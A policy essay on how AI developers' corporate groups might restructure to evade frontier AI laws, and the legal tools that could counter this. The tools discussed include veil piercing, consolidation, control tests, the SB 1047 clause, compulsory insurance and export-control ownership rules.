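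Reed and colleagues object in general to holding any one company liable on the basis of control. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt models know the setting but are often smaller and less expert, and users may know nothing of the risks that arose earlier in the chain. Nobody controls the whole chain, so a single company would be liable for things it could neither know about nor prevent.

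Joint control answers much of this objection, because no single company has to control everything. Reed and colleagues themselves suggest allocating responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Companies with partial duties might still wait for one another to act, but under the GDPR a victim can claim full compensation from any of them, which gives each a reason to check on the others. The AI Act has no such rule for model providers.

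Control is also harder to identify than ownership of shares or chips. A company register doesn't show who can access a model's weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models helps a little. Providers that follow it must set out in writing who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This requirement covers roles inside one provider, but a legislature could extend it by requiring a list of every company that holds a copy of the weights and can retrain, release or shut down the model.

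Companies might also use contracts to move control on paper, and the EU's guidelines allow some of this. Suppose D supplies its model to S outside the EU and clearly forbids its use inside the EU, but S sells a product there that uses the model. S is then the provider, although it had no part in the training. This is fair if D really has no part in the European business, but much less fair if D runs the model on its own servers and knowingly answers requests from S's European customers.

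Under the GDPR, a company that makes the decisions is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor. This test creates uncertainty that a rule about developers would largely avoid. For example, it took a ruling from the EU's highest court to establish that a clothes shop was a controller.

A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by presuming that the developer controls every copy of its model until it shows that someone else has taken control. The developer would then know its duties from the start of training. If a thief took the weights, the developer could end its responsibility for the stolen copy only by proving the theft, which would give it a reason to report the loss quickly. Even then, it should remain liable if it guarded the weights badly.

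## Do companies restructure to escape duties?

Even if the law presumes that the developer controls its model, the parent company can still choose which of its companies is the developer. It can also move staff, money and weights between companies, close one or open another. A group avoids coverage if the law never applies to it, performance if the law applies to a company that no longer does the relevant work, and payment if the company ordered to pay a fine or damages has no money.

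### Five moves open to P

D and W could avoid coverage by dividing a training run or a research budget so that neither crosses the threshold alone, as in the earlier examples. Revenue is harder to split because California and New York add up the revenue of every affiliate, so moving sales from D to W doesn't change the total. To get under the revenue threshold, P would have to let an outsider keep some of the money, as when S's $150 million share left the group just below it. P would hardly give up $150 million a year to avoid writing a safety framework, but if it needed a distributor anyway, it might set the distributor's share to keep the group under the threshold.

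A developer that sells its model after training mostly avoids having to carry out its duties. Suppose D sells the weights to X, an outside company, and X releases the model. D is still a frontier developer because it trained the model, and it probably owes a transparency report, since the sale makes the model available to a third party. After the sale, though, X sees the incidents but has no duty to report them to D or the state. P could get much the same result without a buyer by giving the weights to W and having W deal with the customers, although a New York court might treat D and W as acting in concert.

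A parent company can avoid paying for damage by putting the risky work in a thinly funded subsidiary. Suppose P sets up a new company, R, with $5 million. R rents chips from V, borrows engineers from D, trains the model and hands the weights to W. R is now the frontier developer, and it may file every document on time, so the regulator has no grounds for complaint. If the model causes $400 million of damage, R can pay about 1% of it. The victims could also sue D or W, but they would have to show that the company they sued had itself done wrong, or persuade a court to ignore the separation between the companies.

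Dissolving a company and starting a new one can avoid damages and, for a time, the duties of a frontier developer. Suppose D owes $80 million in damages. P has W cancel D's licence and grant one to a new company, N, which hires D's staff. D has little left except the debt, and P lets it dissolve. Unless a court treats N as D's successor, N does not owe the $80 million. N can also run the old models without being a frontier developer, because it did not train them. It would have no past violations, so it would avoid New York's higher fines for repeat violations.

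If D moves to Singapore but keeps its customers in New York and the EU, it owes the same duties there as before. It avoids those duties only by giving up those customers. The main benefit of moving is that a New York court cannot easily collect from a company whose money is all in Singapore.

### Why a company with little to lose takes less care

A subsidiary with few assets leaves victims unpaid, and it also has less reason to prevent the accident. In the standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that a company with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is all it can lose.

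In the model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the last. If an accident would cause harm *L*, the best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. A company that must pay for all the harm would choose that level. If its assets, *y*, are smaller than *L*, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, assuming it cares only about its average gains and losses.

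Suppose an accident with R's model would cause $1 billion in damage, and R can choose among three levels of safety spending. The last three columns show R's average cost for each choice, which is the safety spending plus the expected payment to victims.

| Safety spending | Chance of an accident | R has $1 billion | R has $300 million | R has $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $100 million | $30 million | $10 million |
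| $10 million | 5% | $60 million | $25 million | $15 million |
| $30 million | 2% | $50 million | $36 million | $32 million |

With $1 billion in assets, R spends $30 million on safety, because that costs it least overall. With $300 million it spends $10 million, and with $100 million it spends nothing. As its assets fall, the average harm to other people rises from $20 million to $50 million and then to $100 million. Following Shavell, the table treats safety spending as separate from the assets a court could take. If R paid for safety out of those assets, the figures would change a little but its choices would not.

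Low assets also affect whether R releases the model at all. If the model would earn $40 million before any of these costs, nobody should release it, because releasing it costs at least $50 million when all the harm is counted. But if R has $100 million in assets, it expects to lose only $10 million, so it releases the model and takes no care. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions.

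The figures above assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it spent less than the $30 million that proper care costs in this example. This gives it a stronger reason to take proper care, because it then owes nothing even if an accident happens. Under negligence, R would take proper care once it had about $400 million, compared with about $670 million under strict liability. Negligence has this advantage only if a court can determine what proper care is, which is difficult while researchers disagree about how to test a frontier model.

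R also has little reason to buy insurance. If a company with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. A law could require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or to insure themselves. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that both requirements may shut out firms with few assets, and that insurance weakens the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe what the company does.

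### Hazardous work and insolvent subsidiaries

Shavell's model describes what a poor company would do, but it does not show that companies make themselves poor on purpose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for evidence of this in industries where work causes disease many years later. Damages in such cases are large, and the delay gives a company time to arrange to avoid paying them. Ringleb and Wiggins therefore expected large firms to hand hazardous tasks over to small firms, which might have few assets or no longer exist when the workers fell ill.

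Ringleb and Wiggins tested whether companies restructure to escape liability with a statistical analysis of how many small firms entered different parts of the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. They concluded that firms spinning off dangerous work may be a significant problem.

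The evidence is indirect, because it comes from the appearance of new firms rather than from decisions to avoid paying. Stricter liability can also draw in new firms that are able to pay, since it changes costs and prices across the industry. A later analysis, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared American states that made polluters strictly liable at different times. Strict liability made toxic releases rarer and less severe. Small firms, partly protected from paying, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. So hazardous work may well move to firms that cannot pay for accidents, but it is uncertain how much of this shift large firms planned.

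The Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) allows a better test of how protection from liability affects the care companies take. The case concerned the Superfund law of 1980, which makes the "owners or operators" of a toxic site pay to clean it up. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent counted as the operator of its subsidiary's site. Three held a parent responsible if it had the power to control the subsidiary, and four if it actually controlled it. The others made a parent pay only in the rare cases where a court would disregard the separation between the companies.

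The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the first two tests. After *Bestfoods*, a parent pays if a court disregards the legal separation between it and its subsidiary, or if the parent itself ran the polluting facility. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and supervising its finances are normal for a parent and do not make it an operator. The ruling immediately gave parents in about half the country much stronger protection, while little changed for the rest.

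Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories filed with the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003, which covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared how emissions changed in areas where the ruling strengthened protection with how they changed elsewhere, controlling for differences between plants and for changes over time that affected a whole parent company or everyone using a particular chemical.

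In the five years after the ruling, plants in the affected areas put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than they otherwise would have, and did 15–17% less to make their production processes cleaner. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution came from taking less care rather than making more goods. Most of the effect was in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's model predicts, since limited liability protects a parent most when its subsidiary cannot pay. Shares in the parents most exposed to the ruling rose by about 1% around the time of the oral arguments, apparently because investors expected them to benefit.

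Factories report their own emissions and some make mistakes, but they have little reason to lie because the law punishes false reports, not high figures. The larger limit here is that these subsidiaries already existed, so Akey and Appel measured how companies behave with a stronger liability shield, but not how many set up subsidiaries to get one.

An effect of 5–9% is also modest, perhaps because another federal law still regulated waste at working plants. This is somewhat reassuring for AI, because safety duties would apply alongside liability. But cleaning up a Superfund site costs $43 million on average, and the worst AI accidents could cost far more. A subsidiary has less reason to take care the further the harm exceeds its assets.

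### Reopening under a new name

American trucking has the best-documented cases of companies that close and start again. Officials call them "chameleon carriers". In August 2008 a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, and 17 passengers died. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses that cross state lines, had ordered the operator off the road two months earlier, but the operator had taken a new identity.

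*Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimated how common it might be for carriers to register again as new companies to hide their past. GAO compared about 326,000 companies that registered between 2005 and 2010 with every carrier on record since 1974. It flagged a new company if its name, address, telephone number or other details closely matched those of an older carrier, and the older carrier had a motive to hide, such as a severe crash, a fine or an order to stop operating.

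GAO flagged 759 newcomers in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Over the six years it flagged 5,640, about 1.7% of all newcomers. Of the flagged companies, 996 (18%) were later in a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of other newcomers. Their crashes killed 217 people and injured 3,561.

A match does not prove evasion. A carrier may register again after a divorce, a death in the family or a move to another state, and two unrelated firms can choose the same name. But GAO found that carriers with a motive to hide were about twice as likely to match a newcomer as older carriers with no such motive, which coincidence alone would not explain. The gap in crash rates is harder to interpret. GAO did not remove companies that registered but never drove, and these probably lower the rate for ordinary newcomers, though a threefold difference is still large.

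The regulator had few effective responses. It had to prove that the new company was the old one in disguise, and after a 2010 decision its lawyers gathered evidence to meet both state and federal standards. The fine for evading the rules was $200 to $500 for a first violation. GAO recommended screening all newcomers by computer, and reported that the agency extended its checks to every new carrier in February 2016. Two bills before Congress in autumn 2026, the SAFE and REVOKE Acts, still target chameleon carriers (Garner-Bunch, *Catching chameleons*, 2026). The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary immediately deactivate certain registration numbers (FleetOwner, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*, 2026).

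A trucking company can move a few vehicles to a new registration and disappear among the 66,000 or so carriers that applied in 2010, but a frontier laboratory would find this much harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, all with famous products and thousands of customers. A small company that strips the safeguards from a published model and sells access to it is more like the trucking company. It needs a copy of the weights and some rented chips, and could reopen under another name within a day. California's regulators would deal with many companies of this size if the state adopted baseline standards for every AI company.

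### What is known about AI developers

Nobody has publicly documented a case of a frontier developer restructuring to avoid an AI law. The merger of xAI and SpaceX in February 2026 comes closest to being a candidate.

SpaceX bought xAI through two intermediary companies in Nevada and kept it as a wholly owned subsidiary, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). Lawyers call this a triangular merger. xAI's debts, contracts and legal liabilities therefore stay with xAI. One of its products, the social network X, was under investigation in Europe over sexualised images of real women and children that the Grok chatbot had produced. The structure helps shield SpaceX from such cases. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer who was not described as working on the deal, told Reuters that insulating shareholders from liability is "a key reason" to buy a business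 through a subsidiary.

So the arrangement limits what SpaceX might have to pay, but people familiar with the deal also gave financial reasons for it. xAI's shareholders could put off paying tax until they sold their new SpaceX shares. The structure also kept the sale from counting as a change of control under xAI's loan agreements. A change of control could have forced xAI to repay billions of dollars at once. xAI had taken on $12 billion of debt when it bought X in 2025, and the combined company had since borrowed at least $5 billion more. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) presents the merger mainly as a rescue for a company with heavy debts and little revenue. Buyers of public companies often use triangular mergers. Neither SpaceX nor xAI answered Reuters' questions.

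The merger does not seem to have taken xAI outside any AI law. xAI was already a separate company, and the merger gave it a richer parent. Under the California and New York definitions, SpaceX's revenue probably counted towards xAI's size even before the merger, if Elon Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that Musk can decide the outcome of shareholder votes. In its stock market filing, SpaceX also listed the EU's AI Act, California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act as risks for its xAI subsidiary, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). This suggests SpaceX did not believe xAI had escaped these laws.

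It is less clear whether xAI could pay for the harm from a very serious accident. The merger valued it at $250 billion, far more than R's $5 million. But most of that value rests on expected profits, which such an accident could destroy, and lenders have claims on what is left. It is also uncertain how far a regulator's order would reach. The Jerusalem Post reported in April that regulators might be able to keep all of SpaceX out of a market, or only xAI.

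Other arrangements that might look like evasion have ordinary explanations. The vehicles that own Anthropic's chips and Meta's Hyperion venture, for example, exist to raise money from lenders and investors. Large companies have many subsidiaries anyway. Akey and Appel cite more than 200,000 subsidiaries among 17,731 listed firms in 52 countries. Some exist to reduce tax, some to keep losses in one business from spreading to another, and some because a company bought a competitor and never merged the two.

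The lack of known cases is weak evidence about how developers would respond to stricter laws. The present laws are new, and the state ones mostly require developers to publish documents and report accidents, with small fines for failing to, so a developer would gain little by restructuring. The factories Akey and Appel studied changed their behaviour when tens of millions of dollars were at stake for each site. A law that made developers pay for catastrophes or hold back profitable models would give them a comparable reason to restructure.

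Even when a restructuring is public, its purpose can be hard to establish. The SpaceX merger was among the most closely reported deals of the year, yet tax, debt and liability could each explain its structure. A regulator who had to prove intent would struggle to show which mattered most unless an email or memo came to light. Victims of an xAI accident would face the same limit on what they could collect, whatever the reason for the structure.

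## Can the law reach past a subsidiary?

Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to the worry about corporate engineering with four techniques from other fields: veil piercing in company law, substantive consolidation in bankruptcy, the integrated enterprise test in labor law and common control tests in banking. Veil piercing and substantive consolidation make a richer company answer for a poorer one's debts. The labor and banking tests determine when a statute should treat several companies as one. Both kinds of rule are needed to deal with P's moves, because D and W can divide a training run so that neither has any duties, and R can owe a great deal but have no money.

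### Veil piercing

The rules for piercing the corporate veil differ by state. In New York, a claimant must usually show that the owner completely dominated the company in the matter at issue and used that power to commit a fraud or wrong that injured the claimant.

Courts rarely pierce the veil just because a company has too little money to pay. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man hit by a taxi sued the cab company's owner, who had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. New York's highest court held that thin insurance did not justify piercing the veil, because the legislature had set the minimum and could raise it. R, with its $5 million, looks a lot like one of those cab companies, except that no statute sets a minimum for it.

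Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) was the first large count of how often veil-piercing claims succeed. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) applied the same method to rulings from 2006 to 2014 and pooled them with two earlier samples, for a total of 662 rulings over thirty years. Courts pierced the veil in 32.5% of them. When the shareholder was a parent company, courts did so in 29 of 142 cases, or 20%, compared with 37% in Thompson's older cases. Tort claims, the kind R's victims would bring, succeeded in 21 of 100 cases.

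Other figures in the same study are more encouraging for a regulator. Government claimants won 29 of 55 cases, and judges pierced the veil in 87 of the 99 cases where they found that a company had too little capital. The second figure probably overstates how much thin capital helps a claimant, because a judge who has decided to pierce has a reason to mention it, and one who has decided not to may leave it out.

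Written rulings are also an unrepresentative sample. *Disputing Limited Liability* (Boyd and Hoffman, 2010) reports that as few as 3% of federal trial court decisions come with a reasoned opinion that is easy to find, and instead follows 690 federal cases from the first complaint. Among the companies of known size, 55% had ten employees or fewer, and small firms were more likely to lose. A subsidiary with several hundred engineers and a famous product is very different from the typical defendant, so none of these rates is a good forecast for an AI case.

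The group's most valuable property may be in W, R's sister company, which owns no part of R. In *Mortimer v. McCool* (2021), a woman badly injured by a drunk driver won a judgment against the company that held a restaurant's liquor licence, then tried to collect from another company with overlapping owners. Pennsylvania's highest court accepted that sister companies could be liable in some cases, but not on these facts. Epps Coulson's *Shared Enterprise Liability and Alter Ego Liability In California Law* explains that the claimant must first pierce from the debtor up to the common owner, and then from the owner down to the sister company. Shared staff and a common strategy are not enough. Some California claimants use a "hub and spoke" theory, under which affiliates are liable if the company at the centre is. In the pooled rulings, 14 of 40 claims against sister companies succeeded, a higher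 rate than for claims against parents.

R's victims would therefore have a small chance of collecting damages from P or W. Veil piercing would not help with the split training run, because it makes one company liable for another's debt, and a company that the statute does not cover has broken no duty under it and owes no fine.

### Substantive consolidation

When related companies are bankrupt, a court can pool their property and debts through substantive consolidation, so that all the creditors share one fund and debts between the companies disappear. Federal appeals courts generally require either that creditors dealt with the companies as a single business or that the companies' affairs are so tangled that separating them would leave every creditor worse off.

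Judges order consolidation, which pools the assets and debts of related companies in bankruptcy, sparingly. In 2005 a federal appeals court refused to consolidate Owens Corning, a building materials maker that asbestos claims had driven into bankruptcy, with its subsidiaries. Banks had lent money relying on the subsidiaries' guarantees, which consolidation would have made worthless. The court called consolidation a last resort. It happens more often when creditors agree to it as part of a plan to reorganise the group.

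P and W are solvent, so a court would be unlikely to pull them into R's bankruptcy. If the whole group collapsed after a catastrophe, pooling its assets could help victims with claims against R, because they would share in the value of W's patents. Lenders to V would resist. Lenders to special-purpose vehicles commonly ask for a law firm's written opinion that a court would not consolidate the vehicle with its parent, and they insist on separate accounts and directors so that the opinion holds.

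### The integrated enterprise test

Many labor laws apply only to employers above a certain size. A small radio station in Mobile, Alabama, took in less than the $100,000 a year at which the National Labor Relations Board would hear a case against a broadcaster, but it belonged to a group whose combined receipts were above that threshold. In 1965 the Supreme Court agreed that the Board could count the group's receipts, and it listed four factors to consider: how far the companies' operations are interrelated, whether they have common management, whether one office controls labor relations, and whether they have common ownership.

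D and W would probably pass. They share an owner, their research is one project, and P chooses both boards. Control of labor relations would mean little in an AI law, but a legislature could substitute control of training decisions. Their combined run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would then make them a frontier developer, regardless of which one did the work.

In *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), a federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the four factors as too vague for deciding whether a tiny subsidiary had enough employees to be covered by discrimination laws. It would count the whole group in three situations: when the ordinary conditions for piercing the corporate veil were met, when the group had split itself up to stay below the threshold, or when the parent had directed the unlawful act. Under that test, a regulator who wanted to add up D's and W's computing power would probably have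 to prove that P divided it to stay below the threshold.

### Common control in banking

Banking law defines control by a company's power over a bank, regardless of motive. A company controls a bank if it holds 25% or more of any class of voting shares, controls the election of most directors, or, as the Federal Reserve finds, exercises a controlling influence over the bank. Companies seek approval before they acquire control, so disputes seldom reach court and there is no success rate to compare with the one for veil piercing.

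Since 1989, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when an insured bank fails, has also been able to charge its losses to other insured banks under the same control. When the Bank of New England failed in January 1991, the FDIC billed its sister bank, Maine National Bank, about $1 billion. Maine National had been solvent until then, but it could not pay, and regulators closed it the same day.

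An AI law based on this model would make W and D pay for R's accident without proof of fraud. It would also be harsh on W's creditors, who may not have known that R existed.

The table shows how the four tools apply to each of P's moves. The last two columns assume that a legislature has written the test into an AI law and made the companies grouped together by the test responsible for one another.

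| P's move | Veil piercing | Substantive consolidation | Integrated enterprise | Common control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and W split a training run or budget | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it |
| S keeps enough revenue to hold the group under $500 million | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| D hands the weights to W | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it |
| D sells the weights to X, an outsider | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
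| R trains the model with $5 million | Sometimes | Only if richer affiliates are bankrupt too | Stops it | Stops it |
| N replaces D | Sometimes | Rarely | Probably | Stops it |

No tool catches the arrangement with S, and perhaps none should, because S is an independent company that really does keep the money.

### The clause in SB 1047

California nearly gave its courts an explicit rule for such cases. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the bill that the governor vetoed, a court would have had to "disregard corporate formalities" and impose joint and several liability on affiliated entities, so that the state could collect the whole sum from any one of them. The court first had to reach two conclusions:

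1. In developing their corporate structure, the affiliates "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
2. As a result of those steps, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or court orders under the bill.

R easily meets the second condition, since it has $5 million and caused $400 million of damage. The first is harder to establish, because P's lawyers would say that a separate company made it easier to hire a research team or bring in an investor, and the word "unreasonably" could lead a court to accept ordinary business reasons. The SpaceX and xAI merger would be a difficult case because it had a mixture of tax, debt and liability motives. The first condition also concerns how the affiliates built their structure, so the clause may not apply if P set up D years ago for innocent reasons and has drained its profits ever since.

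Only the attorney general could have used the clause, because the bill gave nobody else the right to sue over its safety duties. Another provision would have voided contracts that shifted liability for violations to someone else in return for access to the developer's products, so D could not have passed its fines on to S.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains no order to disregard corporate formalities. It does instruct courts to construe the act liberally, which is a much weaker instruction but might help a regulator argue that D and W trained one model together.

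New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law, so it has probably left this question to ordinary company law too, except that it defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert. New York can add to its rules in a way California cannot, because the amended Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could perhaps require a group to report a split training run, but it probably could not make P liable for D's debts without a clearer statute. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar transparency law and probably has no clause that reaches past a subsidiary either.

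### Rules that do not wait for a lawsuit

Except in banking, all of this depends on someone bringing a case after P has made its move. Other fields of law have rules that apply earlier or make the move pointless.

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on the largest online platforms, called "gatekeepers", which it identifies partly by turnover and number of users. Article 13 forbids a company to split its services to get under those thresholds, and the European Commission can still designate a company that does so as a gatekeeper. An existing gatekeeper may not undermine its duties by contractual, commercial or technical means. An AI law with a similar article would let a regulator treat D and W as a frontier developer before their model reached the public. The ban on splitting depends on purpose, so it shares the weakness of SB 1047's first condition, but a regulator can ask for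 documents and reach its own conclusion without waiting for harm.

A company that buys another's assets does not normally take on its debts, but courts make exceptions when the buyer agreed to take them on, the deal amounts to a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the purpose was to escape creditors. N, with D's staff, D's models and the same owner, looks like a mere continuation, though P would point out that N got its licence from W and bought nothing from D. Creditors can also ask a court, usually within four years, to undo transfers that an insolvent company made for less than fair value. This might recover some of the dividends P took.

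California goes further for products. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a ladder whose maker had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer had kept the factory, staff and brand name and went on making the same ladders, and the state's highest court held the buyer liable for the old ladder. X would be in a similar position if it bought D's models and kept selling them under D's name. New York's highest court has declined to adopt this rule. Neither version would require X to report incidents, because successor liability carries over debts, not reporting duties. A legislature would need a separate law to pass those duties to whoever acquires the weights.

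Compulsory insurance deals with R more directly. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more. In return, the law caps what they owe. The required minimum can fall out of date. In trucking, the federal minimum for ordinary interstate freight has stayed at $750,000 since the 1980s. For AI, insurers have almost no accident records to set prices from, and they may refuse to cover a catastrophe at all.

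A guarantee from the parent avoids that problem. The Environmental Protection Agency lets owners of hazardous waste sites show they can pay for a future clean-up with a written guarantee from a parent that meets a financial test. A law could require P to guarantee R's liabilities up to, say, $1 billion before R started training. No court would have to pierce the corporate veil afterwards, because P would owe the money under its own promise. Broadcom and Google have already given guarantees to the companies that finance Anthropic's computing power, so groups of this kind know how to write them.

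A state can also refuse permission to operate. Under the American surface mining law of 1977, regulators may not issue a permit while any mine that the applicant owns or controls is in violation. This stops a mining company from abandoning a ruined site in one subsidiary's name and opening a new mine in its own. The Interior Department also tried to refuse permits because of violations by an applicant's owners, but a federal appeals court struck that down in 1997 because the statute covers only what the applicant itself owns or controls. Under the same wording, P could not get an AI permit while D had unpaid fines, but N could, since N owns nothing. A legislature that copied the rule would need to extend it to the applicant's owners and their other companies. It would also need to require AI permits, which the state AI laws do not. New York's law comes closest, since a large developer may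 not operate a frontier model there without an ownership statement.

### Would evasion be obvious?

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect bad-faith evasion to be "particularly obvious" because so few firms are involved, and a regulator would probably notice a laboratory splitting itself into separate companies.

An official who notices the split would still need a rule for adding D's and W's figures together before concluding that the law applies. The labor and banking tests work because statutes and agencies adopted them for that purpose. A court is unlikely to apply them under an AI law that has no such rule.

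Several of these rules depend on motive, as the phrase "bad-faith" shows, and motive is hard to prove even when a deal is public. A rule that adds up the computing power and spending of every company under common control would avoid that problem, because P's reasons would not matter.

Some also oppose wider liability because they think nobody can predict it. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wrote in 1985 that veil piercing, like lightning, is "rare, severe, and unprincipled". Boyd and Hoffman quote that line, and found that conservative judges were more receptive to such claims than liberal ones, a difference that investors cannot plan for.

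Louisiana's legislature has acted on this worry. The state's courts could previously treat affiliated companies as one for liability after weighing a list of factors, many of them lawful and common in any corporate group. *Act 277 (SB 10)* (Louisiana Legislature, 2024) now lets a court disregard the separation between two companies only on grounds that would also justify disregarding the separation between a company and a human owner. R's victims could no longer rely on the fact that R shared managers and staff with W.

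The doctrine may be less erratic than its critics think. *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?* (Gevurtz, 2025) examined more than 300 recent decisions that upheld a piercing claim. In about three-quarters, the court could rationally have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly taken the company's assets, two grounds that most lawyers accept. The study covered only successful claims, so it cannot show how many deserving claimants lost. In any case, ordinary investors in P face little risk of being held liable. In the pooled rulings and Thompson's together, all 22 attempts to reach a public company's shareholders failed.

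The objection is strongest against rules that a court applies after an accident. It is much weaker against a guarantee with a fixed limit or a statute that counts the whole group's computing power, because P would know the cost before D began training. Both still require a definition of the group, which must settle whether V belongs to it when P owns exactly half of V.

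## How much ownership counts as control: joint ventures, minority stakes and licensing deals

P and an outside investor each own half of V. V has no parent if the law defines a parent as a company that owns "more than 50%" of another, but it has two if the threshold is "50% or more". California's and New York's AI laws don't define "control", so they don't settle the matter.

### The lines laws draw

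The lowest common threshold is 5%. American securities law requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to file a public statement, and New York uses 5% for the owners of privately held AI developers. A 5% holder rarely runs a company, but the filing lets others know that it might try to. Banking law, by contrast, presumes that a company with less than 5% of a bank's voting shares does not control it.

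Banking law treats a shareholder that owns 25% or more of a company as its parent, even if that shareholder has never won a vote. A 25% holder often gets its way in a company with thousands of small shareholders, many of whom don't vote. It usually doesn't if another shareholder owns the remaining 75%, but the law still treats it as a parent.

American sanctions law sets its ownership threshold at 50%. That covers subsidiaries and half-owned ventures, but not a company whose 49% shareholder appoints the whole board.

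The alternative is to judge control on the facts. American securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, contracts or anything else. This test can cover any arrangement, but only after someone has investigated it.

The Federal Reserve has tried to make its own factual test, "controlling influence", more predictable. Since 2020 it has published presumptions for investors who hold between 5% and 25% of a bank's voting shares, and these get stricter as the stake grows. The Federal Reserve presumes control if an investor with 5–10% does business with the bank worth at least 10% of the bank's yearly revenue or expenses. For an investor with 15–25%, the threshold is 2%. It also presumes control if the investor fills a quarter of the board seats or has a contract that restricts the bank's major decisions. The investor can try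 to show that it has no control.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that exporters may not supply with specified American goods without a licence. Until September 2025, the restrictions did not cover a listed company's "legally distinct" subsidiaries. A listed Chinese firm could set up a company in Malaysia and order through it until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found the new company and listed it too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, was meant to remove the need to find and list each subsidiary.

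The rule took effect on September 29, 2025. It automatically restricted any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. BIS copied the figure from the Treasury Department's sanctions rules, partly because exporters should already have been tracing ownership to comply with those. BIS estimated that the rule would add only about 245 licence applications a year, and asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

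The BIS rule on affiliates of listed entities covers ownership, not control, according to the official guidance described in Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). A large minority stake or shared directors are only a "red flag", which obliges the exporter to look further. An exporter that knows of a listed owner but cannot determine the size of its stake must get a licence or find an exemption. Exporters are liable for mistakes even if they did not know the true ownership.

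A committee of several departments can exempt a company above the 50% ownership line or list one below it. BIS also gave some joint ventures a 60-day grace period if the listed company's partner had its headquarters in the United States or a close ally.

The rule had been in force for six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, following trade talks between the United States and China, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025). In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule when it made the extension, so the delay is not evidence for or against a 50% line.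 The old "legally distinct" test applies during the suspension, and the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

### Adding stakes and following chains

Suppose two listed companies own 30% and 25% of a data center firm in Singapore, and a local family owns the other 45%. Neither listed company has a majority, and the family may run the business. Mondaq's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* uses the same two figures to explain the Treasury's method, which adds the stakes together and applies the restrictions because the total is 55%. The Affiliates Rule also adds stakes together, whether or not the owners cooperate. Mondaq's *BIS Expands Impact of US Export Controls With 50 Percent Rule* points out that the firm also faces the same restrictions as its most restricted owner, even if that owner holds just 1%.

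Adding two owners' stakes together makes sense when the worry is that chips will leak, because either owner might pass the chips on. It is a poor test of who runs the firm, because owners who disagree cannot direct it together.

The Affiliates Rule also applies through chains of ownership. Suppose a listed company, A, owns 60% of B, and B owns 50% of C. B is restricted because A owns more than half of it, and C is restricted because B owns 50% of it, even though multiplying the percentages gives A only a 30% interest in C, below the 50% threshold. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) calls this the "light switch" principle, which BIS took from the Treasury.

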